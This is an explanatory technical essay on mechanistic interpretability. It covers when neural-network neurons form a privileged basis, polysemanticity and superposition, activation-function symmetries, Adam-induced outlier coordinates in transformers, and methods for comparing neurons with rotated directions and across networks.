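# When individual neurons form clean families and when the neuron basis is privileged

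## Neurons, features and the choice of axes

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the final output is useful. Because the weights are not written by hand, nobody knows in advance what the numbers computed in the middle of the network stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working back from the weights and these intermediate numbers to the procedure the network carries out.

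*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A program's memory is a long list of numbers, and an engineer without the variable names must first decide which stretches of memory belong to the same variable. Each layer of a neural network also produces a list of numbers, and a researcher must decide which units to interpret. The obvious units are the individual entries, the neurons. They work well in some networks, but in others a single neuron rises and falls for several unrelated reasons, and the meaningful quantities are combinations of many neurons.

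### A layer of two neurons

In a layer with two neurons, each neuron first computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, z = w·x + b, called its pre-activation. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each pre-activation separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. "Neuron" here always means the output of the activation function.

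The two outputs form the layer's hidden vector, which can be plotted as a point on a graph with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. A direction is an arrow on this graph and represents a fixed mixture of the two neurons. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to reach every point in exactly one way, so a basis for this graph has two arrows. The neuron basis is the pair of arrows that run along the axes. Rotating both arrows by 45 degrees gives another basis that describes points equally well.

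A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction. Under this assumption, a feature present at strength s adds s times its direction vector to the hidden vector, and when several features are present, their contributions add up.

Suppose the layer belongs to an image classifier and represents two features, the colour red and a left-facing curve. When neither is present, both neurons have an activation of 5, well above the ReLU cutoff at zero. In one layout, each unit of redness adds 1 to neuron 1 and each unit of curve adds 1 to neuron 2. In another, each unit of redness adds 1 to both neurons, while each unit of curve adds 1 to neuron 1 and subtracts 1 from neuron 2, so the features lie along the diagonals.

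| Input | Features on the axes | Features on the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Redness 1 | (6, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Curve 1 | (5, 6) | (6, 4) |
| Redness 3, curve 1 | (8, 6) | (9, 7) |

The diagonal layout loses no information. Half the sum of the two neurons' readings, minus 5, gives the redness: (9 + 7)/2 − 5 = 3. Half their difference gives the curve. But each neuron is hard to interpret alone, since a reading of 6 on neuron 1 can come from redness or from a curve. The pictures that raise neuron 1 would include red things and curved things, with no common theme.

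### Privileged bases, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's own operations single out, so that rotating the layer changes what the network can compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, and the 2022 paper on superposition developed it. The standard example of such an operation is ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so affects the axes differently from the diagonals.

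A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, as both neurons in the diagonal layout do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Bereska and Gavves call a neuron monosemantic if it corresponds to a single concept.

Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If the two-neuron layer stores three features, with arrows 120 degrees apart, each feature at strength 1 also registers as −½ along the other two. The network can tolerate this interference if the features seldom occur together.

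Chan argues in *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* that polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The two-neuron layer supports this distinction. In the diagonal layout, both neurons are polysemantic, but there are only two features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. With three features, no rotation can do this, because there are only two axes. Polysemanticity is therefore an observation about neurons, and superposition is one of several possible explanations for it. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a rotation fixes the diagonal case but superposition requires a set of more directions than there are neurons.

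The usual tool for finding such a set is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned directions. It usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons, but it is trained to use only a few of them for any one input.

All of this depends on what counts as a "feature", and the term has no agreed definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Olah considers a looser definition, any function of the input, and finds it unsatisfying because it would make a "car and cat detector" as much a feature as a car detector. The choice of definition affects how many neurons are counted as polysemantic, and two researchers can disagree about the same neuron without either misreading the data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,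 point out that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity.

### Inside a transformer block

Language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector begins as an encoding of the token, and a stack of blocks adds to it in turn. The model predicts the next token from the final vector.

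Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens: it reads the residual stream at other positions in the text and adds what it finds to the current one. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each token alone, in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix of input weights, which gives one pre-activation per neuron.
2. It applies the activation function to each pre-activation. The resulting vector is the MLP activations, and its entries are the neurons that people usually mean when they speak of a language model's neurons. There are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.
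3. It multiplies the MLP activations by a matrix of output weights, which brings them back down to the size of the residual stream. This is the MLP output, and the block adds it to the stream.

In the last step, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. One can therefore study a neuron by asking which inputs raise its activation or what it contributes once it is active.

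Many recent models add a gate to the second step. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the MLP computes two weighted sums for each neuron, applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation. It can be strongly positive or negative, so some researchers describe each sign, or "pole", of a neuron separately.

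The residual stream and the MLP output are lists of numbers too, but their entries are not neurons in this sense, because you could rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for axes in a privileged basis.

A circuit is a small set of units and connections, taken from the whole model rather than a single layer, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the model is held at average values. Defining a circuit requires first choosing a type of unit, which can be neurons or learned directions.

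### Addition on a clock face

Nobody has a list of the features to look for in a language model, so researchers test their ideas on small tasks where they can compute almost everything. The standard task is addition modulo p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the task canonical for this kind of work because it is simple to define and what networks learn from it is surprisingly rich.

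With p = 7, the task is arithmetic on a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. Adding 4 to 5 means starting at 5 and moving forward four hours, through 6, 0 and 1, to 2. This is the same as adding 5 + 4 = 9 and then subtracting 7 to get 2.

The features that networks learn for this task are waves over the clock face. A wave of frequency k has the value cos(2πkx/p + phase) at hour x, where k is a whole number. Frequency 1 rises and falls once on the way round the clock, and frequency 2 does so twice. The phase slides the wave along, so that its peak falls at a different place. With p = 7 and phase 0 the values are:

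| Hour x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine wave, so a seven-hour clock has only three distinct frequencies above zero.

Waves suit the task because a cosine and a sine of the same frequency together place each hour on a circle, so adding hours becomes adding angles. When k = 2, each hour adds 2/7 of a turn. Hour 5 is then at 10/7 of a turn, the same position as 3/7, and hour 4 is at 8/7, the same position as 1/7. These angles add up to 4/7 of a turn, which is the position of hour 2.

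Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this procedure inside a small transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible input pairs, and trained on 30% of them. For each candidate answer c, the network's score is close to a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and every term peaks at the correct answer. A single frequency would distinguish poorly between some candidates. With k = 1, a candidate off by one still scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. Their main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

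Most neurons in that network each followed a single frequency. A neuron family is a group of neurons that respond mainly to the same feature or frequency, usually with different phases or signs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network of only 18 neurons, trained with p = 20 on inputs made from three waves. Its neurons grouped by frequency, with phases spread out within each group. All the earlier work surveyed in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also reported separate mechanisms for separate frequencies, which makes modular addition about the easiest case for studying single neurons.

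### Two questions about one network

Anyone studying a trained network has to decide whether to examine its neurons or look for other directions. For language models, Elhage and colleagues reported limited success in 2021 at finding interpretable MLP neurons, and wrote in 2022 that clean ones seemed rare in large models. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, then estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though he warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The choice is also disputed for vision models. *Neuron-Based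 Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that neurons are a worse basis than principal components (the directions along which activity varies most) for AlexNet, an early image classifier.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Whether a layer's axes are privileged depends on the architecture, and one can settle it by reading the network's code before any training. Experiments with altered architectures support this reading. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that new activation functions, built to single out other directions, made activations cluster around those directions instead of the usual axes.

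Whether features lie on the axes depends on the trained weights, so it has to be measured. The 2021 definition of a privileged basis obscured this somewhat by describing an architecture that "encourages" features to align with the axes. The 2022 paper is more careful and treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, with no guarantee that it will be. Chan trained small networks with privileged axes on tasks such as taking the absolute value of each input, with enough neurons for a perfect solution that has its features on the axes. Even when he widened the networks until they solved the task perfectly, they did not seem to learn monosemantic solutions.

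In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are special in practice, although the rotation argument implies that they should be no more special than any other directions. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, because it rescales each dimension separately. An axis can therefore be privileged because of the training procedure, even when nothing in the network's own operations favours it.

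## Check which layers have preferred axes

A researcher can test a layer for privileged axes on paper by rotating its hidden vector and checking whether the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. If it can, the coordinates are arbitrary and there is no reason to study them one at a time. Otherwise, some operation in the network depends on those particular axes.

### The rotation argument

Suppose a layer with no activation function computes h = W₁x from its input x, and the next layer computes y = W₂h. Let R be a rotation and R⁻¹ the reverse rotation. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Rh but leaves the output the same for every input, because W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x. For example, if R turns vectors 45 degrees anticlockwise, the hidden vector (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0), so one coordinate now holds the information that two held before. Any invertible matrix R cancels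 in the same way.

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the order of operations matters:

- Rotating first takes (1, −1) to (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- Applying ReLU first takes (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the rotation then gives (1/√2, 1/√2).

So the reverse rotation no longer works, and two more inputs show that no other matrix can compensate either. Without the rotation, ReLU turns the pre-activations (0, −√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2) into (0, 0) and (1/√2, 0), which later layers can distinguish. The rotation takes the same pre-activations to (1, −1) and (1, 0). ReLU then turns both into (1, 0), so no later matrix can separate them.

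In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) took trained image classifiers and multiplied the pre-activations of one layer by a random matrix. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered the layer's channels and rescaled them by positive factors than when it was a random rotation.

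### What each activation function allows

Reordering and positive rescaling are harmless because they have the same effect before or after ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues generalize this by calling a matrix A a symmetry of an activation function σ if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector of pre-activations z. Multiplying the next weight matrix on the right by B⁻¹ then cancels B, so the network computes the same function as before.

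| Activation function | Changes of axes that the weights can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling |
| tanh, sine | Reordering, sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU, logistic sigmoid | Reordering only |
| SwiGLU and other gated units | The same reordering of both branches, any nonzero rescaling of the ungated branch |

The ReLU row follows from ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), so tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's output unchanged. Sign flips fail because ReLU(2) is 2 while ReLU(−2) is 0. Tanh allows sign flips but not rescaling. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) points out that tanh and sine both satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), but tanh(2) is 0.96 while twice tanh(1) is 1.52. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), SiLU and GELU, both smooth relatives of ReLU, allow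 no rescaling.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach the same limits from an engineering question in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They ask when one can fold a learned scale for each neuron into the weights before the activation function. With ReLU the scale must not be negative, with GELU it must be 0 or 1, and with SwiGLU any scale works.

In SwiGLU, the gated unit of the Llama and Qwen models, only one of the two weighted sums passes through SiLU. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that one can reorder the neurons of such a block without changing its output, provided both branches move together, but cannot rotate them. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes how one can also multiply the sum that skips SiLU by a constant c and divide the neuron's output weights by c. Setting c = −1 swaps the neuron's positive and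 negative poles, so which pole responds to a given feature is arbitrary. Because other values of c rescale the activation, its size means little without the output weights, and a fixed activation threshold can pick out different neurons in two networks that behave identically.

None of the functions in the lower four rows allows two neurons to be mixed. Godfrey and colleagues prove a stronger result for ReLU. The permitted changes carry the positive half of each neuron axis onto the positive half of another. If all of these changes preserve a finite set of rays, those rays must lie along the neuron axes, so one could recover the neurons from the permitted changes alone.

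A layer can be nonlinear without having preferred axes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes nonlinear activation functions that multiply the whole vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. One can freely rotate a layer that uses such a function.

### Going through a transformer

MLP pre-activations and activations have the same privileged axes, because the activation function that turns one into the other acts on each neuron separately.

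Unlike the MLP's hidden activations, the MLP output has no preferred axes, because nothing acts on its coordinates one by one before the block adds it to the residual stream. The two vectors are one matrix multiplication apart and easy to confuse, but the choice between them affects how many units a circuit needs.

An attention head computes a value vector for each token, takes a weighted average of these vectors and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Averaging rotated vectors gives the rotated average, so the output matrix can undo any rotation of the values. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses such rotations in Llama-style models, with a separate one for each head. A rotation cannot mix heads, because each head averages over tokens with its own weights. Attention values therefore fall into blocks, one per head, with no preferred axes inside a block. In models where several heads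 share one set of values, the output matrices for those heads must all undo the same rotation.

Rotating the residual stream means adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it for the same rotation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works through the algebra, in which the MLP activations between those matrices stay unchanged.

Normalisation complicates this. Most models rescale the stream each time a block reads it, and the general formula, which He, Noci and colleagues (2024) give in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, is

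Norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm uses the whole formula. RMSNorm leaves out μ and β and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. The steps affect the axes differently:

- Dividing by the root mean square depends only on the vector's length. The vector (3, 1) has length √10 before and after any rotation, so this step favours no axis. It does forbid stretching, which narrows the harmless changes from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections.
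- Multiplying by γ treats each coordinate separately, but the next reading matrix can absorb γ into its own weights, and one can then rotate the stream as before. The next layer's bias can absorb β.
- Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). This singles out one direction, which is a diagonal and not a coordinate axis. Rotations that keep this diagonal in place are still harmless.

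The computation in a model with RMSNorm therefore has no preferred direction in the residual stream, and with LayerNorm it has only one, the diagonal along which all coordinates are equal. During training, though, each entry of γ is still a separate parameter tied to one coordinate.

### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, its coordinates should all be similar in size. A feature with a random direction in d dimensions contributes about 1/√d of its strength to each coordinate, or 1/36 when d is 1,280. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those of any other.

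Elhage and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, counting a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers somewhere in the test text. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values dominate. A vector with one coordinate at 36 and 1,279 coordinates at plus or minus 1 has a kurtosis above 300.

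A kurtosis of 3 is the baseline because the coordinates of random directions, and of sums of such directions, follow a bell curve. The model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were randomly rotated. A high kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule that out.

The team then tested the possible causes:

1. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that subtracts no mean and has one learned gain for all coordinates, and therefore favours no axis. The model performed as well as before, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
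2. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help a model to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. The team rotated every weight matrix of the trained model. Its loss, about 3.02, barely moved.
3. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from and write to it. With the same rotation everywhere, the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers themselves used. With a different rotation at each connection, the outliers nearly vanished, and the model performed just as well.

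The outliers thus depended on all layers sharing the coordinates in which their weights are stored. This led the team to suspect Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1), ignoring the sign and the learning rate. Adam's first step goes along (1, 1) because the division evens out the two components. In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (√2, 2√2). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (√2, 0) in the old coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, while gradient descent's does not. The team had no direct proof that Adam was responsible and acknowledged that they might have missed another cause.

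In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which makes it an impractical replacement for Adam.

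The post calls this conclusive, but later experiments complicate it. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. The paper also replaces the softmax, the function that makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, with softmax-1, which lets a head attend to nothing. The table gives the results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters.

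| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared gain | softmax-1 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | One shared gain | softmax-1 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared gain | softmax-1 | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | softmax-1 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared gain | Ordinary | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, a gain per coordinate | softmax-1 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 188.4 |

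The first four rows support the hypothesis about Adam. RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately, and SGD does not. OrthoAdam also predicts text about as well as Adam, so the model does not need the outliers. But the last three rows show that removing Adam's bias toward the axes is not always enough. The ordinary softmax seems to matter mainly for the first token of a text, to which idle heads attend by default. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere. The learned gains are a broader problem. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers form without them, but this does not rule out that the gains contribute.

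He and colleagues also found two ways to remove most of the outliers. One was to switch to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, their version of kurtosis was 5 with SOAP and at least 25 with every Adam setting they tried. The other was to keep Adam and remove the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis then peaked below 10, against more than 600 for the standard design. They attribute the outliers to an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that scale each weight separately. Their LayerNorm result seems to conflict with the last row of the table, but the two teams measured kurtosis differently and rotated differently, so we can't tell from these numbers which is right.

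Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning does little. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, an optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, and found small differences in both directions across eight benchmarks.

The outliers may still be useful. *S2D* (2026), reviewing this work, concludes that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of training, while the dominant directions in the weights carry meaning. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in a set of modern language models mostly help to predict frequent tokens. Adam can explain why such a function ends up on a coordinate axis, even if the function is real. A huge residual coordinate is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the other thousand or so coordinates are good units too.

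### Moving the axes on purpose

George Bird's *The Spotlight Resonance Method* tests the cause of preferred axes in hidden layers with an activation function by moving the privileged axes. The method rotates an arrow through a full circle in the plane spanned by two privileged directions. At each angle, it measures the share of activation vectors that point within a fixed angle of the arrow, such as 26 degrees. It repeats this for every pair of privileged directions. If activations cluster along the axes, the share peaks whenever the arrow passes one. If they avoid the axes, it peaks in between, and if they have no preference, it stays flat.

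Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. He used gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so that only the activation function favoured any directions. Ordinary tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Bird's version measures the vector along a different set of directions b₁, b₂, …, applies tanh to each measurement and builds a new vector from the results. The directions can be a rotated copy of the usual axes, or there can be more or fewer directions than axes.

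After training, the activations clustered around the new directions. Sweeps through the ordinary neuron axes or random directions gave almost no signal, and neither did untrained networks. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the layer he measured, so the learned weights must have caused the clustering; tanh could not have squashed the vectors towards the new directions. However, when he used evenly spaced directions, one more than the layer had dimensions, activations in the small models settled between the directions instead of on them.

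This shows that the activation function determines where the clusters form. But every network in the study had privileged directions, so it doesn't show whether clusters would form without them. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders using ordinary tanh with autoencoders using a version that shortens the whole vector according to its length, and so treats all directions alike. The two functions agree along the axes but differ in between. For example, ordinary tanh maps (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while the other version maps it to (0.63, 0.63). With ordinary tanh, activations tended to collapse into separate clusters arranged around the axes, while with the other version they stayed spread out continuously. A similar comparison with leaky ReLU supported the result.

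The two studies make a good case that a coordinate-wise activation function can cause alignment by itself. However, they cover small autoencoders, not language models, where Adam and normalisation also act on the axes. Finding a cluster on an axis also doesn't establish that the axis represents a feature. Bird found a few neurons that seemed to separate pictures with sky or water from pictures without, but he picked those examples by hand, and other neurons didn't show this pattern.

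### Privileged axes without clean neurons

A layer can have privileged axes without its features aligning with them, as in the two-neuron image classifier whose features lie on the diagonals. Both neurons stay well above zero on these inputs, so ReLU does nothing and the layer behaves like a linear one. The next matrix can then read redness from a diagonal as easily as from an axis. According to the rotation argument, a rotation would change the output for some possible input, but that input may never occur.

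Shared axes do not determine where features go in trained networks either. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start. If both had the same features with one neuron for each, reordering and rescaling the neurons should have been enough to connect them. Connecting them this way lowered accuracy by less than about 10% at most layers, but a connection that could mix neurons freely did clearly better. The two networks may have learned somewhat different features or spread the same features over their neurons in different ways.

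A layer can even contain neurons that contribute nothing to its function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue ways to change a network's hidden activity without changing any output, such as splitting a neuron into several copies or adding a group of neurons whose contributions cancel. They built networks that compute exactly the same function, yet the similarities between hidden responses to different inputs in one network are almost uncorrelated with those in another. The simplest addition is a neuron whose output weights are all zero. It could respond cleanly to a single feature, and a researcher who looked only at which inputs activate it would not learn that it has no effect on the output.

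## Test neurons against other directions

A neuron that responds to one recognisable thing is weak evidence that neurons are the right units, because other directions in the layer may respond just as selectively. Researchers can test this by scoring neurons and random directions in the same layer with the same method and comparing the results. A direction's activation is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so any score computed from a neuron's activations can also be computed from a direction's.

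Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations near (9, 3) for pictures of dogs and near (2, 8) for pictures of cars. The pictures that most activate neuron 1 are all dogs, but so are the top pictures along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, where dogs score about 8.5 and cars about 7.1. Trained layers tend to give similar pictures similar activations, so the top pictures for almost any direction will have something in common. Without comparing the neuron to other directions, a researcher would attribute to the neuron a property of the whole layer.

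### Two results on image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet. For each neuron, they collected the held-out images that activated it most, then did the same for random directions. Both kinds of collection had clear themes. For example, the top digits for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole, not in individual neurons. However, they judged the images by eye and did not count how many directions had a theme.

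Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a numerical score. They assembled images in which people had labelled regions with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Their units were the channels of a convolutional layer. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. They scored each channel in four steps:

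1. Find the threshold that the channel's activations exceed at 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation is above the threshold.
3. For each concept, add up the area where marked and labelled regions overlap, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Count the channel as a detector for its best concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

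The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The cutoff is lenient because an overlap of 8% is enough when the marked and labelled regions are equally large. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff altered the counts but not the ranking of networks.

They applied the method to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which has 256 channels. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. The number fell gradually as they applied larger fractions of the rotation. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the drop reflects only how well single axes match concepts. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and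 found that both lost detectors.

These findings are compatible with the 2013 result because the two methods cover different inputs. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, and acknowledged that these images do not explain what happens on other inputs. IoU also counts images where the concept is present but the activation is low. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images consistently contain heads, but which has a lower IoU over the whole data set than the best single channel. About a fifth of the detectors also remained after the rotation, so anyone browsing the rotated directions would still find some convincing ones.

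Godfrey and colleagues repeated the dissection test on layers with and without an activation function. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, the number stayed the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function there, the number rose. This supports the argument that the activation function makes the axes special. But the two networks without that activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation had fewer to eliminate.

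### Rotating before or after the activation function

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can work with rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, rotated their output and retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, got a very different result with a small image classifier that had 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell sharply, about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

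The results differ because Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations, which later weights can undo, while Brown and colleagues rotated the pre-activations, which later weights can't undo. The interpretability test should therefore use rotated activations, because rotating the pre-activations produces a worse network, whose directions would not be a fair baseline.

### Matching neurons across networks

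If a task strongly favours certain neurons, networks trained from different random starts should learn similar ones. Neurons have no natural order, so a researcher comparing two networks must first decide which neurons correspond. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this by matching neurons one to one.

Brown and colleagues used such an assignment on pairs of ResNet20 classifiers, choosing the pairing with the highest total covariance between activations. Widening the networks up to 32 times hardly changed the match. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Other researchers had noticed that wide networks lose little accuracy when one reorders their neurons and averages their weights. Brown and colleagues found that this loss also shrinks with width without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is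 random, so much of the effect seems to come from wide networks tolerating noise rather than from their neurons converging. The match improved clearly when two networks shared the same two frozen early blocks.

One-to-one assignment requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction. Suppose one network has N neurons and the other has M. Each neuron in the first network has a weight of 1/N to distribute, and each neuron in the second must receive a total of 1/M. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from neuron i to neuron j, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their activations on the same inputs, the soft matching score is the largest possible value of

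Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ.

For layers of equal size, the soft-matching score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. When sizes differ, it matters that each neuron's total matching weight is fixed. For example, suppose a six-neuron network contains copies of all the neurons in two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common. If each neuron in a small network is paired with its most similar neuron in the large one, both small networks match the large one perfectly. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5, because half of the large network's neurons have no counterpart in it.

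Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's activations and recomputed the score. For image classifiers trained from different random starts, the score was highest at the original neuron axes and fell as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the networks had different architectures or were trained on different image datasets. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report similar agreement between networks with different training objectives, between individual brains, and between brains and networks.

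Separately trained networks agree on their neurons more than they would on random axes, but far from completely. Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion partly because they compared trained pairs with untrained pairs, while Khosla and Williams compared each pair with a rotated version of itself. Agreement doesn't show that the neurons are interpretable, since two networks could learn the same unintelligible ones. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden neurons have no meaning people can recognise.

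Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two networks must share neurons under certain conditions. Suppose that at two successive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's pre-activations exactly into the other's. Call a ReLU neuron "used" if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and its output weights are not all zero. Every used neuron in the first network then has its own counterpart in the second, up to rescaling. If solving the task takes at least m used neurons and the layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of them must match.

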